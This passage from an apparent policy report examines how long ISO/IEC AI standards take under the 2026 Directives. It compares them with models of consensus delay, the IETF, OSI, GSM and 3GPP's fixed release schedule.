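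The chart predates the 2026 Directives, the common rules of ISO and IEC, which set a separate time for each step. The table is based on the shortest comment period for the committee draft and the assumption that the committee needs only one draft.

| Step | Time in the 2026 Directives |
|---|---|
| Members comment on the committee draft | 8 weeks |
| The secretariat compiles the comments | Up to 4 weeks |
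| The secretariat submits the enquiry draft after consensus | Up to 16 weeks |
| All national bodies vote on the enquiry draft | 12 weeks |
| The committee answers comments and prepares the final text | Up to 16 weeks |
| The central office sends out the final draft | Up to 12 weeks |
| All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |
| The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |
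| Total | Up to 80 weeks |

The comment period and the two votes take 26 weeks, or six months. The other 54 weeks are upper limits, so an efficient committee could use fewer. If every step took its full allowance, a project with a 36-month deadline for publication would have about a year and a half left for drafting and argument.

The official development time also leaves out the vote on the proposal, which normally lasts 12 weeks and can drop to eight.

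The shortest route to publication can take as little as nine months, according to *Komitéarbeid* (2025), a course for committee members run by Norway's standards body, Standard Norge. The proposed text goes straight to the enquiry vote and skips the working draft, the committee draft and the final vote. This works only if the text is finished before the project starts and the enquiry vote leads to no technical changes. Even then, at the recent rate of one new leading AI model about every seven weeks, the lead would change five times before publication.

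The chart also helps show where two of SC 42's standards lost time. In a 36-month project, the enquiry vote should open after about 26 months and publication should follow about ten months later. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, reached its enquiry draft on time but took another 13 months to publish. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, was already about six months behind at its enquiry draft and needed about 12 more months to publish. In both cases, the steps after the enquiry draft took two or three months longer than planned, even though the committees had by then agreed on most of the text.

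### Volunteers, meetings and comments

The people who write standards usually have other jobs. Standard Norge estimates that an active international participant spends more than 100 hours a year on the work, plus travel to one committee meeting and two or three working-group meetings. At 100 hours a year, an expert would contribute about 190 hours over 23 months of drafting, or less than five full working weeks. The ITU reports that some company staff put in far more. But a committee that wants broad agreement also has to wait for the members with less time.

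Each country also has to work out its own position. Many national bodies run a mirror committee, a group of domestic experts who follow an international committee and advise on how to vote. In Norway, members spend more than 40 hours a year on this work and attend one to four meetings. An eight-week comment period may therefore leave time for only one national meeting, and a country that misses the comment period may raise its objection later, when the text is harder to change.

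SC 42 held its first plenary in April 2018 and its fourteenth in October 2024, or about two a year. Working groups meet more often and a committee can make many decisions by correspondence, but disagreement can send a draft back to a meeting. Under ISO/IEC rules, this happens if two P-members (the countries that must vote and contribute) object to the secretariat's plan for a committee draft. If the meeting does not settle the matter, the secretariat has up to 12 weeks to issue another draft, members get at least eight weeks to comment, and the secretariat has up to four weeks to compile the replies. One extra round can take more than five months, on top of the wait for the meeting.

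Committees must respond to every comment at the committee and enquiry stages. A country's vote against an enquiry draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. This rule discourages purely political objections, but it also means that every counted vote against a draft gives the committee more comments to answer. Comments on the final draft, however, normally wait until the next review of the standard.

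Countries can also disagree because their laws and markets differ. The Directives allow a committee to accommodate such differences by including a limited number of clearly justified options. Options make agreement easier, but a treaty that cites the standard would then have to say which option its parties must follow.

Turnover adds to these delays. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that replacements often reopened points that a committee had nearly settled. But formal opposition is rarer than the delays might suggest. In the final ballot on SC 42's Technical Specification on bias, one member voted against and 11 abstained. The committee had presumably settled most disagreements by then, and the abstentions suggest that many members had no strong view.

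### Consensus as a war of attrition

A committee may also be slow because its members gain by waiting. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) presents a mathematical model of consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives way.

In the model, two firms each propose a technology for a standard. Each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. The committee can choose only one, with no compromise between them, and the firms cannot pay each other to agree. Both firms prefer either standard to none, but the firm whose proposal wins gets a larger share of the benefit. Every year of delay makes the eventual standard worth less to both.

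A firm that concedes ends up using its rival's proposal, so conceding is worth the same to it whatever the quality of its own. Because winning is worth more to a firm with a better proposal, that firm waits longer and the weaker one concedes first. The process is therefore slow but selects the better technology.

Farrell and Simcoe derive how long a firm with a proposal of quality *q* will wait before it concedes:

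*t*(*q*) = (*v* / *r*) × [ln *μ* − ln *K*(*q*)]

Here *r* is the rate at which delay reduces the value of an agreement, and *v*, the measure of vested interest, is the difference between the winner's and loser's shares divided by the loser's share. *μ* is the average quality of proposals. *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals of at least quality *q*, so it falls as *q* rises and the wait gets longer.

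If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula becomes *t*(*q*) = −(*v* / *r*) × ln(1 − *q*²). If *r* is 0.3, a year of delay reduces the value by about a quarter. The sponsor of the weaker proposal gives way first, so the quality of that proposal determines how long the dispute lasts.

| Winner's share compared with the loser's | Quality of the weaker proposal | Length of the dispute | Value left at the end |
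|---|---|---|---|
| 20% larger (*v* = 0.2) | 0.5 | 2 months | 94% |
| 20% larger (*v* = 0.2) | 0.9 | 13 months | 72% |
| Twice as large (*v* = 1) | 0.5 | 12 months | 75% |
| Twice as large (*v* = 1) | 0.9 | 66 months | 19% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show when waiting for the better proposal is not worthwhile. In the last row, the better proposal can be at most about 11% better than the weaker one, and the firms lose 81% of the value in finding out which it is. They would have done better to toss a coin at the start. When vested interest is small, the dispute is short and the committee gets the better proposal with little loss of value.

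Farrell and Simcoe also consider a neutral participant who does not know which proposal is better but can end the dispute by choosing one at random. Choosing immediately avoids delay but does nothing to favor the better proposal. Letting the firms hold out for a while and then choosing can be better than choosing immediately or never stepping in, because a firm with a poor proposal will often have conceded by then. The neutral participant could be a government agency with a deadline, a member with a casting vote or a large customer. Rules that reduce vested interest, such as conditions on how firms license their patents, also shorten the dispute.

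In the model, faster technology alone does not make a dispute longer. If delay becomes more costly, *r* rises and the firms concede sooner, although they lose the same share of the value. Stronger vested interests increase that loss, and they could grow in AI if companies expect to gain from having their own testing method in a standard.

The model fits a dispute over rival technologies better than one over safety. It assumes that compromise is impossible, but committees can often compromise on a safety rule, for instance by choosing weaker wording. A firm may also prefer to have no safety standard at all. It would then have no reason ever to concede, so its patience would not show that its arguments are good. Large firms may also hold out longer than small ones because they need the standard less urgently.

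The model cannot show how much of a real delay comes from this kind of holding out, but it suggests that delay depends on the rules and on what the participants have at stake. Other evidence shows that development times can change a great deal. Farrell and Simcoe cite an IEC annual report that gave a mean development time of 87 months in 1991. By 1999 the IEC said it had developed a fifth of its standards in less than three years.

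### Commercial conflict at the Internet Engineering Task Force

Simcoe tested the link between commercial interest and delay using records from the IETF, whose drafts and email discussions are public. Its early members were mainly academic and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from private-sector organisations rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

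The study covers 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Simcoe measured the time from first submission to last revision. He measured commercial interest as the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that were commercial in the year before a draft appeared, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Commercial groups might also work on harder technical problems than academic groups, so simply comparing the two could be misleading. Simcoe therefore used a baseline of documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards, such as experimental ideas and advice on implementation. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but firms have little reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slowed standards but not these documents, conflict over the standards would be the likely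 cause.

Simcoe found that each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the baseline. Commercial participation rose by 30 points over the period, which implies a slowdown of about 7.8 months. Simcoe's other estimates ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or roughly four to twelve months in total. The effect was largest in areas closest to the user, such as applications, where firms were innovating fastest.

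Standards with authors from universities and non-profit organisations took about three to six months longer, although some estimates were not statistically significant. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able to make deals because they usually worked on only one or two standards and had no patents to trade. If the same is true in AI, adding more academics and campaigners to a committee could slow its work even if they attend every meeting.

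The average IETF standard took 774 days, a little over two years. The average document that was not a standard took 595 days, almost 20 months, although nobody had much to win or lose from it. Conflict was therefore not the main reason that IETF documents took a long time. The IETF has no national ballots, so drafting, review and revision alone can take more than a year and a half.

The eight months can't simply be added to an estimate for SC 42, because the IETF works by "rough consensus", which a working group's chair judges, and the study covers standards that make systems work together. Email addresses are also an indirect measure of conflict. If people sometimes fought over the baseline documents, the study would understate the effect. It also does not show whether the extra time was wasted, since a longer dispute may produce a better standard.

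ISO/IEC 42001 may have involved less conflict of this kind, because a management standard does not require a committee to choose between rival companies' technologies, but it still took 40 months. This suggests that part-time work and repeated rounds of comments delay SC 42 more than commercial rivalry does. Testing this with a study like Simcoe's would be hard, because standards bodies publish little about who drafted what.

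### The time limits in the 2026 Directives

ISO and IEC have responded with stricter deadlines. Under their earlier timetables a committee that missed a limit had to act to avoid eventual cancellation, and SC 42 often did so by extending its limits. Clause 2.1.6 of the 2026 Directives makes cancellation automatic for projects, and clause 2.2.4 does the same for preliminary work items:

- A project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months is cancelled by the central office.
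- A project must also have reached the enquiry stage six months before that limit, which normally means by month 30.
- An International Standard can receive one extension of up to 12 months.
- A preliminary work item that has not become a formal proposal within 24 months drops out of the programme.

The 36 months do not include the approval and publication stages. If a project reached the approval stage on the last permitted day, the central office could take up to 12 weeks to send out the final draft, the vote would last six weeks and publication could take another six. The standard would come out after about 41 or 42 months, slightly longer than SC 42's median of 40. With the extension, it could take more than 53 months. The rules would therefore stop the slowest projects without requiring a typical one to go faster.

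They would have affected some of SC 42's past work. ISO/IEC 23894 reached its enquiry draft after about 32 months, and ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency, took at least 43 months, so both would have needed the extension. ISO/IEC 42001 might just have finished without it.

A committee can pause the official count of a project's development time while laboratories compare their results from the same test. This could matter for AI test methods, which would benefit from such trials, but the actual wait would then exceed the official figure. Under the Directives, committees should also cancel a project, or turn it into another type of document, if it is likely to finish so late that the market adopts something else.

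One early reaction came from a long-time member of SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security. ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, published in July, three months before the new rules took effect on 5 October 2026, raises several concerns:

- Committees may publish less polished standards if they run out of time to discuss comments fully.
- A national body that dislikes a standard could deliberately draw the committee into side issues until the project reached its limit.
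- Groups may avoid forward-looking subjects, because they will need a fairly settled aim before they start the 24-month clock.

The member calls these comments personal and "somewhat cynical or jaundiced", and gives no example of deliberate obstruction. The post also says the strict limit applies only to full International Standards, but Clause 2.1.6 covers all projects except preliminary ones and reserves only the extension for International Standards. A Technical Specification would therefore have less time to recover from a delay.

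The concern about obstruction is plausible, because a deadline changes what an opponent can gain by waiting. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a neutral party ends the dispute by choosing one of the proposals, so the industry gets a standard. ISO instead cancels a project that misses its deadline, which is what a country or firm that wants no standard would hope for. Farrell and Simcoe also point out that a threat to end without a standard may not be credible if the participants can start again.

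The rules give some protection against obstruction. An objector has no veto, and in doubtful cases a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting can move a draft to the enquiry stage. If a committee cannot resolve the technical issues in time, it can still publish a Technical Specification, which has a lower status than an International Standard. But that would not satisfy a treaty that required an International Standard.

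By early December the new limits had applied for only about two months, too short a time to show whether standards are appearing sooner or committees are cancelling more of them. The mobile-telephone body 3GPP instead closes each release to new features on a fixed date.

### Adopting documents written elsewhere

ISO and IEC can save most of the drafting time by adopting a document that another organisation has already written. The *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists two routes for this under the old rules of the joint committee for information technology, the fast-track procedure and "PAS transposition". PAS transposition, which turned an outside organisation's specification into an International Standard, is easily confused with the Publicly Available Specification, a lighter type of document that a committee can publish itself. The 2026 Directives replace the old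 rules with one adoption process, open to two kinds of proposer.

A committee's secretariat, a P-member or a closely involved liaison organisation can propose an existing document from any source, if its owner agrees. An outside organisation, such as an industry consortium, can also apply to become a Recognized Submitter. The committee votes on the application for eight weeks. If two thirds of the P-members voting approve, the organisation holds this status for two years, with possible five-year extensions. It must normally submit its first document within six months, with a report explaining how the document meets ISO's and IEC's criteria.

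In either case, the P-members vote for four weeks on whether to start adoption. All national bodies then vote on the document in the usual 12-week enquiry, with the usual thresholds. The two votes take 16 weeks, and publication can follow directly. An organisation with a finished text could therefore have an International Standard in well under a year, although the official figure would not include the months or years it spent writing the text.

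Adopting an existing document saves time by skipping the stages in which nationally appointed experts draft the text and the committee comments on successive versions. At the enquiry vote, technical comments that are not urgent wait for a future revision. If a comment requires an immediate change, the adoption stops, unless the organisation has agreed to let the document continue through the ordinary procedure. National bodies can in effect only accept or reject the document as it stands.

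Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees considered the faster procedures more open to capture by companies. A consortium decides who takes part in its drafting, and firms outside it have little chance to change the result later. CEN and CENELEC faced a similar trade-off between speed and protection from capture in 2025, when they shortened the procedure for some of their AI Act standards.

A committee that only needs a Publicly Available Specification can move faster still. If the document already exists outside ISO and IEC, the chair can start the ballot without a committee vote on opening the project. The only compulsory stage is an eight-week vote within the committee. A treaty could therefore take a requirement from such a specification within months, but with much weaker evidence of international agreement.

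Adoption also affects how quickly a standard can change afterwards. The outside organisation can keep responsibility for maintaining its document, but every revision must go through the adoption process again. For a document that will need frequent changes, a committee can instead ask the technical management board, which supervises the committees, to appoint a maintenance agency. The board approves the agency's rules and must specifically authorise any updates it makes to the document. Within that authority, the agency could in principle keep a list of AI tests current without a full revision each time.

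## Whether standards can be written before the technology settles

A committee that needs 40 months to write a standard could make up some of that time by starting before the technology is on the market. Formal standards bodies tried this in the late 1980s, when computing was changing faster than they could write standards for it. In *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, Byrne and Golder describe the hope that these standards would act as "change agents" and guide the market.

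Some of these early standards succeeded, while firms largely ignored others. Economists who have studied why, mostly in telecommunications and computing, attribute the difference to how likely the design was to change and how much firms had already invested in something else.

### Anticipatory, participatory and responsive standards

Engineers often draw the life of a technology as an S-shaped curve of performance over time. Performance improves slowly while firms try rival designs, then quickly once one design dominates, and slowly again as the technology nears its physical limits. In *A framework for standardization in telecommunications and information technology* (2001), Mostafa Hashem Sherif of the telephone company AT&T used this curve to classify standards by their timing.

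| Class | Stage of the technology | What the committee writes down | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Introduction, before products are on the market | The concepts, features and interfaces that products will need | ISDN digital telephone lines, Bluetooth |
| Participatory | Growth, alongside the first products | Refinements based on experience with those products | The V.90 standard for modems |
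| Responsive | Maturity or decline | Practice that already works | TLS, which secures web connections |

Later work, including *Standards' Dynamics Through An Innovation Lens* (Egyedi and Sherif, 2008), calls the middle class "enabling" standards. V.90 is an example. Several manufacturers already sold 56-kilobit-per-second modems, each with its own design. According to *Understanding ICT Standardization* (Abdelkafi, Bekkers and colleagues, 2021), a textbook from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, the chip makers then agreed on a common design at the ITU because they feared that a divided market would stay small.

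The classes overlap in practice, and a standard's date does not always match its place on the curve. *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* (Ho and O'Sullivan, 2015) points out that a large system contains several technologies, each with its own curve. In AI, text chatbots are further along than agents that operate other software, although the same model may run both.

Ho and O'Sullivan also report a scheme by Knut Blind and Stephan Gauch that matches types of standard to stages of research. Terminology standards come first, during basic research, because researchers need common terms. Measurement and testing standards follow as the work turns towards applications, and interface standards follow as firms develop products. Standards for compatibility, quality and limiting the number of variants come last, when products spread to a mass market. Under this scheme, a committee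 could reasonably write a technology's vocabulary many years before its quality requirements.

### The costs of being early and of being late

*Paradoxes in LET standardisation* (Hoel, 2013) quotes Carl Cargill, a writer on standardisation, who described the timing of standards as a paradox. A standard should stay reasonably unchanged, so the right time to standardise a design is when it has stopped changing, but a design that has stopped changing is dead.

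When a committee sets a standard early, nobody has much experience with the alternatives or knows what users want, so it may choose a poor design or include features that turn out to be irrelevant. Ho and O'Sullivan therefore advise giving an anticipatory standard a well-defined scope and only the minimum features needed to get a market started. A committee can also specify the result a product must achieve and leave the method open, which restricts later designs less.

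How often industries get stuck with an inferior standard is disputed. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists kept using although some people claimed the rival Dvorak layout was faster. Abdelkafi and colleagues doubt that Dvorak was better, and argue that if it had been, some entrepreneur would have profited by persuading users to switch. That argument assumes an entrepreneur could have persuaded enough of them, which is the point in question.

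Early standards can also speed up a technology's development. The economist Peter Swann compares standardisation to pruning a tree, which removes some branches so that the rest grow further. Without a standard, firms duplicate one another's work on many slightly different products. Research and standardisation overlapped in the development of the MP3 audio format. The Fraunhofer institute in Germany began its research on audio encoding in 1987, the committee that standardised the format formed in 1989, and the standard came out in 1992, years before portable players were common. Fraunhofer later earned more than €100 million from licences.

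A committee that sets a standard late has better information but less freedom to choose. By then, firms have built factories and trained staff around designs that do not work together, and each firm will lose money if the committee chooses a different design. Ho and O'Sullivan give the world's incompatible television transmission standards as an example.

A committee that waits for implementation experience can also prevent developers from gaining it. Hoel, who worked on standards for educational technology, describes a deadlock between two arguments, that nobody should standardise anything before an implementation exists and that developers have nothing to implement until somebody agrees on a specification. Hoel thinks governments should break this deadlock in a market as fragmented as education.

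### The narrow window and excess inertia

In a 1986 working paper about "narrow windows, blind giants and angry orphans", the economic historian Paul David examined when a government can usefully intervene. He focused on technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as telephone and computer networks. A small early lead can become permanent because new users join the larger network and make it larger still.

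Public action is cheap and effective only for a short time, before one system has built up a large lead. David calls this period the "narrow window." The government has the most influence when it knows least about which system is better, so he calls it a "blind giant." His "angry orphans" are the users of the losing system, who have paid for equipment that nobody will maintain. David suggests that the best policy may sometimes be to delay the market's commitment, for instance by keeping a rival system alive until people have learned more about both.

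In 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled what happens when firms already use one standard and a better one appears. If the firms have identical preferences and all know it, they all switch. But if each firm is unsure what the others want, they may all keep the old standard even though all would gain by switching. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

Two firms may both stay with an old standard even when both would gain by switching. Suppose each gets a value of 10 from the old standard while the other also uses it, and each would get 12 if both moved to the new one. A firm that moved alone would get only 4, because it could no longer exchange anything with the other. If a firm believes there is a 60% chance that the other will follow, moving is worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 on average, which is less than 10, so it stays. The other firm reasons the same way, and each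 gets 2 less than if both had moved. A firm would need to be more than 75% sure of being followed before it moved first. Waiting also lets a firm switch later if the other goes first.

Farrell and Saloner found that when two firms both want to switch to a new standard, communication overcomes the inertia that could otherwise keep them on the old one. Communication can worsen the inertia when their preferences differ, because a firm that prefers the old standard can discourage the other from switching by saying so. An early standards committee lets firms communicate before they have an old standard to abandon. Once they adopt a standard, inertia makes it hard to replace, even if it is a bad one.

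### A worked example: standardise now or wait a year

Suppose a good common standard is worth 100 to an industry over its lifetime, and a committee can publish one now, based on the current design. If the design changes within a year, which has probability *p*, firms would have to spend 40 on replacing equipment, retraining staff and repeating certifications. On average, standardising now is worth 100 − 40*p*.

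If the committee waits a year, it will know the design and avoid that risk, but firms will spend the year on incompatible versions. Farrell notes in later work that compatibility lets users share information and combine components from different makers, and makes it cheaper for new firms to enter the market. The fragmentation cost *F* is the value of these benefits for a year, so waiting is worth 100 − *F*.

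The committee should therefore standardise now if *p* is less than *F* / *C*.

| Probability that the design changes | Standardise now | Wait, if fragmentation costs 10 | Wait, if fragmentation costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 90 | 70 |
| 25% | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| 50% | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| 80% | 68 | 90 | 70 |

If the loss from fragmentation is 10, the committee should go ahead only when the probability that the design proves wrong is below 25%. If the loss is 30, it should go ahead unless that probability is above 75%. An industry whose products must connect to one another can therefore accept a much less certain design than one whose products work separately.

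The cost of replacing the standard, *C*, matters as much. If a treaty cites the standard and the parties have to ratify each change, *C* might double to 80, and the first threshold would fall from 25% to 12.5%. If the committee writes the standard loosely enough that firms can adapt at half the original cost, the threshold rises to 50%.

The example assumes that the committee can publish at once. If the design has a 25% chance of changing each year and the committee takes 40 months, there is about a 62% chance that the design will change before publication. The committee can revise its drafts, but not easily after the enquiry draft. ISO/IEC 42001 came out 13 months after its enquiry draft, and the chance of a design change over 13 months is still about 27%.

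It also assumes that a year's wait removes the uncertainty. If the design is equally likely to change every year, the committee will face the same choice annually. Each year of waiting then costs *F*, while keeping a standard and replacing it when necessary costs an average of *pC* a year. Frontier AI may be closer to this situation than to one where the design settles after a wait.

### OSI and TCP/IP

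In 1977, ISO set up a subcommittee for Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a project to write standards that would let computers from different manufacturers communicate. Companies mostly sold networks that worked only with their own machines, so the committee was trying to design a common system before a market for one existed. Its reference model, which divides communication into seven layers, came out in 1984 as ISO 7498. Committees then had to write the protocols for each layer, the rules that computers would follow.

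OSI was early for the commercial market but not for the technology. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn had published the design that became TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols. The US Defense Department's research network, ARPANET, switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Later that year programmers at the University of California, Berkeley released a version of the Unix operating system that included it, which let universities connect their computers without waiting for anything further.

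Governments still backed OSI. In 1988 the United States published a rule that required federal agencies to buy OSI-compatible network products from August 1990. By then the TCP/IP network was growing quickly, OSI products were expensive and scarce, and their buyers would have had few others to connect to. The rule could not reverse TCP/IP's lead, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

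The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. In *Standards, trade and competition in the emerging Global information Infrastructure environment*, David and Steinmueller (1996) doubted that the internet offered an entirely credible alternative model, because its standards were contributing to serious congestion. They thought the proposed solutions pointed towards absorbing the internet into the public telephone network. Telephone companies have since largely done the opposite, moving their calls onto internet protocols.

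Some of OSI survived. Engineers still use its seven layers to describe networks, including those that run on TCP/IP, and web browsers check a site's identity using certificates in the X.509 format, which came out of the OSI work on directories.

### GSM

Digital mobile networks did not yet exist in 1982, when CEPT, the association of European post and telephone administrations, set up the Groupe Spécial Mobile to design a mobile telephone system for all of western Europe. Countries ran incompatible analogue networks, and a car telephone from one often stopped working at the border.

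The group developing GSM compared eight prototype radio systems in Paris in 1986 and chose the basic radio design the following year. In June 1987 the European Community required its members to reserve part of the 900 MHz radio band for GSM. That September, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum in Copenhagen committing them to open networks in 1991. The first specifications were ready in 1990, and the first call took place in Finland on 1 July 1991. Most operators opened their networks from 1992. By 2004 GSM had more than a billion subscribers.

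GSM took nine years from the first committee to the first call, far longer than SC 42 has taken on any of its standards. In *When is Standardization Slow?*, Sherif judges the speed of standardisation by how well it meets users' needs. By that measure GSM was on time, because European users had no digital system to switch from.

The project had several advantages over OSI. No rival digital network was already in service in Europe, and the committee had measurements from working prototypes before it chose. The biggest difference was probably the memorandum, in which the buyers promised one another to build the same network by the same date. This removed the uncertainty that causes excess inertia in Farrell and Saloner's model. OSI had many supporters, but few of them were bound to buy or sell anything by a particular date.

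According to Ho and O'Sullivan, GSM was also only partly anticipatory, because some parts defined a platform for future growth while others took account of market feedback.

Choosing early had a drawback for Europe, because GSM committed operators to one way of sharing the radio band before a newer one, CDMA, reached commercial service in the mid-1990s. European engineers later used a form of CDMA for UMTS, the next generation of mobile networks. Operators replaced the older method when they moved to UMTS, and few people would now call the original choice a mistake.

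Two cases cannot show how often early standards succeed. Both are also interoperability standards, for which the cost of fragmentation is unusually high.

### Vocabulary, management and tests for AI

Most AI standards serve purposes other than compatibility. Roberts and Ziosi note that there has been comparatively little demand for standards that connect one company's advanced models to another's, because the models do not need to fit together. A developer loses little if its competitor uses a different safety test, so *F* is low for the industry and waiting looks attractive. Waiting is less attractive for a regulator, who cannot compare two models tested in different ways, and for the public if a dangerous model goes untested in the meantime. Part of the disagreement about timing is therefore about whose losses to count.

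Vocabulary is the best candidate for an early standard. Blind and Gauch put it first, other standards depend on it, and the seven layers of OSI suggest that terms can remain useful after the technology they were written for disappears. A committee can usually add a definition without changing existing ones, as SC 42 is doing for generative AI. Defining a term early is riskier if a law uses the definition to decide which systems it covers, because changing the wording then changes people's legal duties.

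Management standards are harder to place on Sherif's curve. Abdelkafi and colleagues describe one kind of responsive standard as codifying best practice inside an organisation after the product's design has stabilised. ISO/IEC 42001 is responsive as a management standard because it copies much of its structure from older management standards on quality and information security. It is closer to anticipatory as an AI standard, since developers had little agreed practice for managing frontier models in 2023. Its AI-specific part could therefore omit something important, though firms can add their own controls.

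Protocols that connect AI agents come closest to the economists' cases. Each new user makes such a protocol more valuable, and firms have already begun to build on Google's Agent2Agent. If a standards body wants a say in how agents identify themselves or obtain permission to act, David's argument implies that it should intervene now, while switching is still easy. The OSI case suggests that publishing a standard will not be enough if a free, working alternative is spreading at the same time.

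Opinions differ most sharply over tests. Faveri and colleagues draw four lessons from nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet, one of which is to set standards for definitions and measurement early. Their plan for governments begins with an 18-month phase that includes early standardisation. Abdelkafi and colleagues give some support to the nanotechnology precedent. They report that Germany led the world in nanotechnology research but did not gain a leading market position because its national standards work started late. They also say that standard test methods make products in such fields easier to compare.

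Roberts and Ziosi think the formal standards bodies should wait until a matter has settled, and Cihon thought a standard for measuring capabilities had to follow fundamental research.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern measurements of different things. Particle size means the same thing when microscopes improve, so an early standard for measuring it can last. A set of hacking tasks stops measuring much once models can complete all of them, and METR's task suite ran into a similar limit within months. In the example's terms, *p* is close to 100% for a fixed list of tasks, and no plausible fragmentation cost would justify making such a list an international standard.

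Early work would do better to focus on how testers report their results. Whatever the tasks, readers need to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, how much computation it used and whether its safeguards were on. A standard for this information would make today's incompatible tests easier to compare, which would lower *F* while the committee waits for better methods.

For the tests themselves, ISO and IEC can follow David's advice to delay commitment by publishing several competing methods as Publicly Available Specifications. Testers could then try them side by side before one became an International Standard. A treaty that named a single method at the start would give up that option, and its parties would be choosing when, on David's account, they knew least.

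## Mobile telephone standards and the fixed release schedule

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for 4G, 5G and 6G mobile networks. It works by consensus, as SC 42 does, but since 2019 it has closed a new set of specifications every 15 to 24 months. Standards bodies from Japan, Europe, the United States and South Korea founded it in 1998 to write a third-generation successor to GSM, according to Devopedia's *3GPP Release*.

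3GPP's record is good evidence that consensus is not inherently slow. But a typical feature still takes more than two years to specify, and companies have stronger reasons to finish a mobile standard than to finish an AI safety standard.

### Seven releases and their dates

3GPP groups its specifications into numbered releases. Each release adds functions to the previous one and is a complete set from which manufacturers can build a mobile network. Each has a freeze date, when 3GPP stops accepting new functions for it.

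The freeze dates for Releases 15 to 20 come from 3GPP's *Releases*, which gives no start dates. The start dates come from other sources, which count from different events, so the table names the event. TechTarget dates the approval of Release 16's content to June 2018, and Devopedia dates the approval of Release 18's to December 2021. According to 3GPP's *Release 15* (2019), 13 studies for Release 17 were already in progress at the end of 2018. Chen and Jain (2024), who chaired two of 3GPP's three main groups, put the start of work on Release 19 in the first quarter of 2024. For Releases 20 and 21, the table uses the start dates in 3GPP's portal, as summarised in StreamingMeme's *3GPP Details 20 Mobile Telecommunications Releases, Including Open Release 21*.

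Earlier plans are harder to find. Electronics Notes' *3GPP Specification Release Numbers* gives an expected date for Release 17, and in September 2021, 3GPP set the date for Release 18.

| Release | Start | Planned freeze | Actual freeze | Months from start to freeze | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (first 5G) | No date found | No date found | 22 March 2019 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 16 | June 2018 (content approved) | No date found | 3 July 2020 | 25 | Unknown |
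| 17 | By December 2018 (first studies) | About September 2021 | 18 March 2022 | At least 38 | **About 6 months** |
| 18 | December 2021 (content approved) | December 2023 | March 2024 | 27 | **3 months** |
| 19 | Early 2024 (work began) | No earlier date found | September 2025 | 18–20 | Unknown |
| 20 (includes 6G studies) | 14 March 2024 (portal date) | March 2027 | Still open | 36 (planned) | None announced |
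| 21 (first 6G) | 4 November 2025 (portal date) | December 2028 | Still open | 37 (planned) | None announced |

Much of the variation in these durations comes from their different starting points. 3GPP calls the start dates on its portal approximate, because work often moves from an unfinished release into the next. Release 18 gives the fairest comparison with SC 42. It took 27 months from approval of its content to the freeze, and 30 months to its end date, when the detailed protocols become stable. SC 42's International Standards have taken a median of 40 months from approval to publication. These figures leave out earlier discussion, which in 3GPP can begin a year before the content is approved.

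3GPP is therefore perhaps ten months faster per project. Its regularity is a bigger advantage, because a feature that misses one freeze usually has another chance within two years.

Both releases with a known earlier schedule were late, Release 17 by about six months and Release 18 by three. The pandemic forced 3GPP to meet online, which probably contributed to the delay in Release 17. ISO/IEC 42001 missed its limit by a similar amount, four months.

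### How a feature gets into a release

Under ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), a company that wants a new function proposes a work item with a defined scope, a schedule, a named manager and at least four member organisations willing to do the work. If the idea is complicated, the group may first carry out a feasibility study, which ends in a technical report.

The specification work then has three stages:

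1. The requirements describe the service from the user's point of view.
2. The architecture divides the work among the parts of the network and sets out what information passes between them.
3. The protocols define the exact messages that phones and network equipment exchange.

Each stage has its own freeze, so engineers writing the protocols can rely on an architecture that has largely stopped changing. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the 5G part of that release. The requirements froze in June 2025. The architecture was due to be at least 80% complete in June 2026 and fully complete that September. The protocols are due in March 2027, and the machine-readable code that defines their messages is due in June 2027.

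Releases overlap, so engineers can study future features while colleagues finish current ones. When the architecture of one release freezes, the groups propose dates for the next. At the end of 2018, before Release 15 had frozen, 83 studies for Release 16 and 13 for Release 17 were under way. The overlap is limited, because 3GPP could start full work on Release 18 only after the functional freeze of Release 17.

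Decisions also follow a calendar. 3GPP's three main groups, which cover radio, services and architecture, and core networks and terminals, hold their plenary meetings together for one week every March, June, September and December. Working groups meet in between and can make some decisions by email. A proposal that is not ready for one plenary can go to the next three months later, whereas SC 42 holds about two plenaries a year. Companies take part directly as members, so a release has no equivalent of ISO's 12-week vote by national bodies.

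### When a feature is late

If a feature is not ready by the freeze, 3GPP's rules favour keeping the date. The group can drop the feature or move it to a later release, and may have to remove unfinished text already in the specifications. If the feature needs only a few more months, the group can ask for an exception, which generally lasts no longer than two quarterly meetings. TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* describes the groups' efforts to minimise these exceptions.

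3GPP can postpone the whole freeze if so many important features are late that the release would contain little of value. Under the rules, groups should keep to the date "insofar as is possible", so whole releases can still run late.

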